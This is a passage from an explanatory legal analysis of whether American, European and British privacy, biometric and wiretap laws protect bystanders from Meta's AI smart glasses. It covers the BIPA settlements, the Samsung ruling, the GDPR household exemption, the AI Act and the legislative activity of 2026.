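Meta has already paid large sums under both acts. Illinois users sued under BIPA over the faceprints that Facebook computed from uploaded photos to suggest tags, and the company agreed to a $650 million settlement, which became final in 2021. Meta decided that November to shut the system down, but in July 2024 it still agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its past use.

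The EFF puts the total cost of Meta's facial recognition at nearly $7 billion, but this includes a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 over Facebook's privacy practices in general. Confusing face recognition settings were only one of the allegations in that case. The two state settlements over the feature, which suggested tags, come to $2.05 billion.

In the federal settlement, the company agreed to get its users' consent before running face recognition on them. Maria may not be a user, so it is unclear how much that promise would help her.

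The settlements show what a company will pay to avoid a trial, but they aren't rulings that it broke the law. They are also of limited use in judging NameTag, because Facebook scanned the photos and kept the faceprints on its own servers, so it could hardly deny having them, while NameTag computed faceprints on the wearer's phone.

### A faceprint on someone else's phone

For several years, judges in Illinois disagreed about whether a company "collects" a faceprint that its software makes on a customer's device.

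In 2021 a federal judge let a lawsuit go ahead over Apple's Photos app, which groups pictures of the same person. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple stored faceprints on the phone, that owners couldn't see or delete them or turn the feature off, and that only Apple could access the data. Biometric Update's *Court rules Apple possesses users biometric data privacy suit goes ahead* reported the preliminary ruling that Apple could be in legal possession of data stored on someone else's phone.

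An Illinois appeals court ruled the other way in 2022, in a case about Apple's fingerprint and face unlocking. It held that the device and software are tools the user employs to capture her own biometric data. The user could also turn the features off and delete the data, and nobody had alleged that Apple kept a copy on its servers.

On 7 August 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin adopted the second view. The case concerned Samsung's Gallery app, which scans every saved photo for faces, makes a template of each face and groups photos of the same person. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, reproduced on FindLaw, the judges decided that a company must have some control over biometric data before it can "possess", "collect", "capture" or "obtain" it, and that supplying the software isn't enough.

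They compared the app to a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to project a scene onto paper. An artist can use one to draw accurate portraits and keep them in a portfolio, but the company that sold the prism doesn't control the portraits.

In its ruling, the court described Samsung's customers as photographing themselves, "friends, family, and other passersby", with the resulting templates staying on their own devices. Maria's faceprint would be in much the same position. If Meta never received it or had access to it, Meta would have a strong defence under BIPA, even without her consent.

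But the Samsung plaintiffs lost partly because they didn't allege that Samsung could access, modify or use the templates. In Meta's case, Buchodi found that the company could add faceprints to NameTag's index remotely. A plaintiff could argue that this amounts to control, at least over the index.

Maria's faceprint, however, was in the folder for unrecognised faces, and nobody has shown that Meta could access that folder. Someone on the wearer's contact list would have a stronger claim if Meta had computed their faceprint on its servers and sent it to the phone. BIPA might then protect a Facebook friend of the wearer better than a stranger, which is roughly the opposite of what most people would want.

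Continuous sensing might also weaken the comparison with Samsung. The court stressed that users take pictures voluntarily and that Samsung didn't force them to photograph faces. Someone wearing glasses that take 360 photos during a coffee chooses to switch them on but doesn't decide to take each photo. It is hard to guess how much weight a judge would give that.

The opinion also makes the June code findings more valuable. The judges accepted that customers know much less than companies about how products work, but still expected plaintiffs to come to court with specific facts. Security researchers have already supplied such facts for NameTag, which few people could do for a typical app.

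WLF (2026), a commentary for companies by lawyers at Mayer Brown, published by the Washington Legal Foundation in September, says the decision has limits. A company that can still access the data, or receives it on a server, will probably need another defence. The lawyers advise clients to keep biometric data on the user's device and give up any ability to access it. That would benefit bystanders, since a company could not lose or reuse a faceprint it never had, but it would also let the company avoid asking for their consent.

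The ruling binds only federal courts in those three states. The judges were predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would read the act, and that court could still disagree.

If the wearer does the collecting, the wearer could be breaking the law. BIPA applies to any "private entity", which the act defines to include individuals. On that reading, the wearer needed Maria's written release and owes her $1,000 or more. No court appears to have applied the act to someone wearing AI glasses, and many judges would probably be reluctant to. To sue, Maria would also have to find out the name of a stranger in a café.

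BIPA also covers voiceprints, which are measurements that identify a person by their voice. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) describes a state court letting a lawsuit proceed on behalf of every Illinois resident who had used Apple's Siri assistant since September 2014. Apple's records showed more than 13 million accounts in the state with a device that could run Siri. The court hasn't decided whether Apple made voiceprints, and the class includes only people who used Siri themselves. The act could apply to the glasses if they identified speakers by measuring their voices, but a plain transcript of Maria's conversation wouldn't be a voiceprint.

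### The conversation at the next table

American law protects conversations more strongly than faces, and has for much longer. Ambrose notes that all 50 states have laws on recording conversations, many of them from the 1960s.

Federal law and most states allow someone to record a private conversation if one participant agrees, and that participant can be the person recording. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's agreement. Lawyers call these rules one-party and all-party consent.

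| Conversation | One-party consent | All-party consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wearer and Priya | Lawful, because the wearer agrees | Unlawful without Priya's agreement, if the talk is private |
| Maria and her friend | Unlawful if the talk is private, because neither agrees | Unlawful if the talk is private |

Even in a one-party state, the wearer's agreement doesn't count as consent to record Maria's conversation, because the wearer isn't a party to it. A microphone that listens all day will pick up many conversations like hers.

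Maria's difficulty is showing that her conversation was private in the legal sense. Federal law protects speech only when the speaker expects that nobody is intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation. She would probably lose if she spoke loudly enough for the whole café to hear, but her case would be much better if she spoke quietly and the microphones caught what a person at the wearer's table couldn't have heard. She would also have to show that the interception was intentional, and the wearer could reply that they only wanted to remember their own meeting.

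The super-sensing design reportedly discards raw audio, but that might not help the wearer or Meta legally. The federal wiretap act defines intercepting a conversation as acquiring its contents with a device, and the definition doesn't require a stored recording. Software that turned Maria's words into text and then discarded the audio would still have acquired the contents.

The federal act exempts hearing aids that bring a person's hearing to no better than normal. It has no similar exemption for memory aids, though one would help a veteran with a brain injury.

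Today's glasses probably cause few problems of this kind. Hamburg's data protection authority tested the 2023 model and found that almost nobody except the wearer could trigger the "Hey Meta" command, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026). The authority attributed this to the microphones' arrangement. False activations were rare, though the word "metamorphosis" could cause one.

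It is unclear how courts would treat glasses that listen continuously. Next Reality's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Concerns* found no published case about smart glasses from a state that requires all parties to consent to a recording. At least one complaint in the litigation over the current glasses alleges wiretapping, so there may be a ruling before continuously listening glasses are released.

### Private use in Europe

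In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including an ordinary photo. It prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless a narrow exception applies, such as that person's explicit consent. *Smart glasses*, a page by Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, notes that glasses with facial recognition would process biometric data.

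NameTag didn't find a match for Maria, but it made her faceprint to check who she was, so the extra protection should apply to her as much as to someone it recognised. The Hamburg authority concluded that both the wearer and Meta would have to meet the stricter rules if facial recognition were on.

The wearer's main way around this is the household exemption. The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activity, so nobody needs a legal basis for a family photo album.

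The leading judgment on the limits of the household exemption concerns František Ryneš, a Czech man who put a camera on his house after attacks on it. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that this wasn't a purely household activity, because the camera covered a public space and pointed outwards from his property. The court said protecting his home and family could still be a legitimate interest, and it didn't forbid such cameras altogether.

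The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this case law to glasses in October. Its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) applies the exemption to sharing a video with one friend and to using the glasses for personal translation in a private context, but not to posting the video on a public account or wearing the glasses for work. The board wants regulators to read the exemption narrowly and decide case by case.

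None of those examples fits someone who records strangers in a café all afternoon and shows the footage to nobody. *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, an analysis by the German law firm Noerr, argues that the exemption permits purely private use. The Hamburg authority compares a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers to someone wearing a body camera. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarises the authority's conclusion as a general rule against recording anyone outside the wearer's close family and friends.

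The law firm's view is more convincing for the occasional holiday photo, because few people would want a tourist to need a legal basis for photographing everyone in front of the Eiffel Tower. Hamburg's view is more convincing for continuous sensing. Glasses that photograph the surroundings every few seconds are much more like Ryneš's camera than a tourist's, and they are more intrusive than his because they move with the wearer.

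Without the exemption, the wearer needs a legal basis. The wearer can't rely on Maria's consent if she doesn't know about the camera, and the Hamburg authority found that the capture LED is so easy to miss that it doesn't inform bystanders. The wearer could instead claim a legitimate interest, but the authority thinks the bystander's interests would usually outweigh it. It makes a possible exception for blind and partially sighted wearers, who may need the camera to find their way and whose cane or guide dog often lets others recognise them, though each case still needs its own assessment. The authority was discussing ordinary images, so this wouldn't by itself permit faceprints.

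### Meta's own duties in Europe

The household exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the tools. According to the EDPB, the maker of the glasses or the provider of the AI may be responsible for the processing even when the wearer is exempt. The EDPB gives the example of a provider that analyses an image that includes other people to answer the wearer's question. Such a company can't leave it to wearers to inform bystanders.

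Storing the data on the phone is a less useful defence for Meta in Europe than in Illinois. Under European law, responsibility depends on who decides the purpose of the processing and how it works, and the EU's highest court has held that organisations can share responsibility for data that one of them never sees. Meta would have designed a system that scans every face in view and decided what happens to faces it doesn't recognise. Meta could answer that the wearer decides whether to use it, much as a camera owner decides what to photograph. The EDPB says only that makers "may" be responsible, so the point isn't settled.

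The reported super-sensing design also follows one part of European regulators' advice and conflicts with another. In June the French privacy regulator, CNIL, collected the positions of its G7 counterparts in its *Compendium of G7 data protection and privacy authorities approaches* (2026). The compendium cites a 2014 recommendation that companies delete raw sensor data as soon as they have extracted what they need, which the reported design does. But it adds that several jurisdictions forbid collecting and storing data "just in case" it becomes useful, and an assistant that stores information from the whole day does this.

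AI training makes the wearer's legal position worse. Since May 2025, Meta has trained its models on European users' interactions unless they object. The Hamburg authority concluded that a wearer who hasn't opted out can't rely on the household exemption, because the data goes to a company that uses it for its own purposes. The wearer and Meta then become jointly responsible for data about bystanders, and neither has a realistic legal basis for processing it. If that is right, many European wearers have been breaking the law by not opting out.

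Meta can cite a 2025 decision by an appeals court in Cologne, which let it train AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Hamburg distinguishes that case because those users had an account, heard about the plan and could object beforehand, none of which was true of Maria.

National criminal laws apply even to recording that the GDPR exempts. CNIL's *Smart glasses* cites a French offence of recording a person's image in a private place without consent, which carries up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. A café isn't a private place for this purpose, but the same article of the penal code also protects words spoken privately or in confidence, wherever they are spoken. If Maria were in France, she might therefore have a stronger complaint about the microphone than about the camera.

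### Why the AI Act doesn't settle it

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned real-time facial recognition in public places when it is used for law enforcement purposes, with exceptions such as finding a missing person. The ban doesn't cover a private person who uses facial recognition to learn a stranger's name.

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, including its rules on biometric data, so a ban that covers only the police does not mean the EU allows consumers to do the same thing.

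Another ban in the act, in force since the same date, is more relevant to consumer glasses. It prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, whoever does the scraping. This would be an obstacle to glasses that could name anyone with a photo on the public web. It may not stop Meta from computing faceprints from pictures on its own services, which it wouldn't need to scrape.

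The act also classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, and not only when the police use it. NameTag seems to fit the definition, since it would identify people without their involvement by comparing their faces with stored ones. Meta would then have to manage the risks, test the system's accuracy and document how it works. Under the act as passed, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this type. If the start is postponed and Meta launches recognition before the new date, it could avoid the duties for a time. They apply to companies and professional users, not to people using the glasses privately.

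### What governments did in 2026

Most of the year's activity has produced guidance, complaints and unfinished bills. The American entries below come mainly from Sataua, and the European ones from Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*.

| Place | Measure | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Senate Bill 1130, requiring a prominent recording signal on wearables from 2028 | Vetoed in September |
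| Louisiana | Duty to tell people in a direct conversation about recording or transcribing | Enacted |
| Pennsylvania | Required recording light and a ban on identifying non-users by biometric data | Approved by a House committee in October |
| EU | EDPB statement on smart glasses | Adopted on 13 October, not binding |
| EU | Changes to the GDPR that would ease AI training | Member states agreed their position in October, not yet law |
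| Netherlands | Regulator's advice not to buy AI camera glasses for general use | Issued on 19 November |
| Netherlands | Lawsuit to halt sales of Meta's glasses | Ruling expected by 24 December |
| Germany | Criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers | Filed in August |
| Germany | Consumer federation's lawsuit against Ray-Ban | Filed on 24 November |
| Britain | Petition to ban sales | No bill reported |

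California's bill would have helped Maria more than most. It required a signal noticeable enough to alert a reasonable person nearby whenever a device captured sound or video, apparently even if the recording wasn't saved to the gallery. Disabling the signal would have been punishable by up to a year in jail. Newsom agreed that invasive uses "demand a legislative response", but thought the bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, opposed it. The bill's author hasn't said whether she will try again.

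Louisiana's law is the only new American statute in the table. It covers transcribing as well as recording, so a wearer there couldn't avoid it by arguing that a transcript isn't a recording. But it applies to direct conversations, so it protects Priya but not Maria.

Of the three state measures, only the Pennsylvania proposal is aimed at facial recognition. *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (Littlechild, 2026) described what appears to be the same measure, House Bill 2603, in June, when it included fines for retailers. Pennsylvania's two-year legislative session ended on 30 November, and no report suggests that both chambers passed the bill before then. If they did not, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

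The United States has no general federal privacy law. Ambrose wants Congress to pass one and opposes rules written specifically for glasses.

In Germany, much of the argument is about the capture LED. A law on privacy in digital services bans devices that look like everyday objects and are meant for recording people unnoticed. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the agency that enforces the ban doesn't think it covers Meta's glasses, because the light makes recording recognisable, but that Hamburg's data protection commissioner disagrees. HateAid, the campaign group behind the criminal complaint, found that 61% of adults didn't correctly recognise the light as a recording signal. The agency's reasoning would be very hard to defend if Meta sold glasses that sensed all day with the light off.

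German industry wants to avoid a ban. *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital trade association, Bitkom, recommends public education and better product design instead, and argues that sensing doesn't necessarily involve recording. Bitkom's own survey gives regulators some reason to be stricter. In it, 43% of Germans aged 16 or over had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76% didn't want others to record them with such glasses.

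Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position on the glasses. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said at a ministers' meeting around the start of December that benefits for medicine and disabled people don't exempt the devices from EU law. She also said she was confident in the existing rules.

Yet one of those rules may soon become weaker. The member states' version of the GDPR changes would explicitly recognise a company's legitimate interest as a basis for training AI. It would also drop the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed, so a company could sometimes continue despite an objection. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this would reduce people's control over their data. Bystanders would suffer most, because people can object only if they know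 a company has their data.

Britain has done less. Its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies its general guidance on connected devices, under which private use can be exempt but public posting generally isn't. British rules also require consent before a company stores or reads information on a user's device, but that protects the wearer, not Maria. In September 2024 the regulator accepted an augmented reality app for smart glasses into a programme that helps companies develop products lawfully. The app is a small-scale version of the memory assistant. It reminds users about tasks and objects around the house and helps them recall information. Digital Watch reports that Iain Rice, a professor of industrial AI at Birmingham City University, has warned that Britain's privacy rules weren't designed for real-time AI surveillance.

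### Does no law protect bystanders?

The claim is false as stated. In Illinois and Texas, and almost certainly throughout the EU, Meta would need Maria's consent to receive her faceprint on its servers. Recording her quiet conversation could be illegal in nearly every American state. The Warrington voyeurism case showed in January that a British court could already punish a man for what he recorded with smart glasses.

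The claim is nearly true in the narrower case where the faceprint stays on the phone of a private individual in the United States, as it does in the design Meta built. The Samsung ruling makes it hard for the person whose face was scanned to sue the company under the strongest state law, and most other states offer less protection.

Ambrose is right that many existing laws apply to glasses, and sensibly suggests that governments also ban accessories that defeat the recording light, just as many states ban covers that hide licence plates from toll cameras. Such a ban would deal with owners who misuse the product, but it wouldn't help when the light stays off because Meta designed it that way.

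Most of these laws also depend on Maria finding out. "The first hurdle is: Do you know that you are filmed?" Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs HateAid, told Soares. Even if Maria noticed the glasses, she couldn't tell whether they had made a faceprint or a transcript. Women who have found videos of themselves online have still had little help. Police in two countries turned away one of them, the events organiser.

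A regulator or consumer group can enforce rules about what companies may sell without waiting for a bystander to complain. The Amsterdam lawsuit is the nearest test of this. The Dutch groups want the court to halt sales, require changes to glasses that people already own, and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of anyone in the Netherlands.
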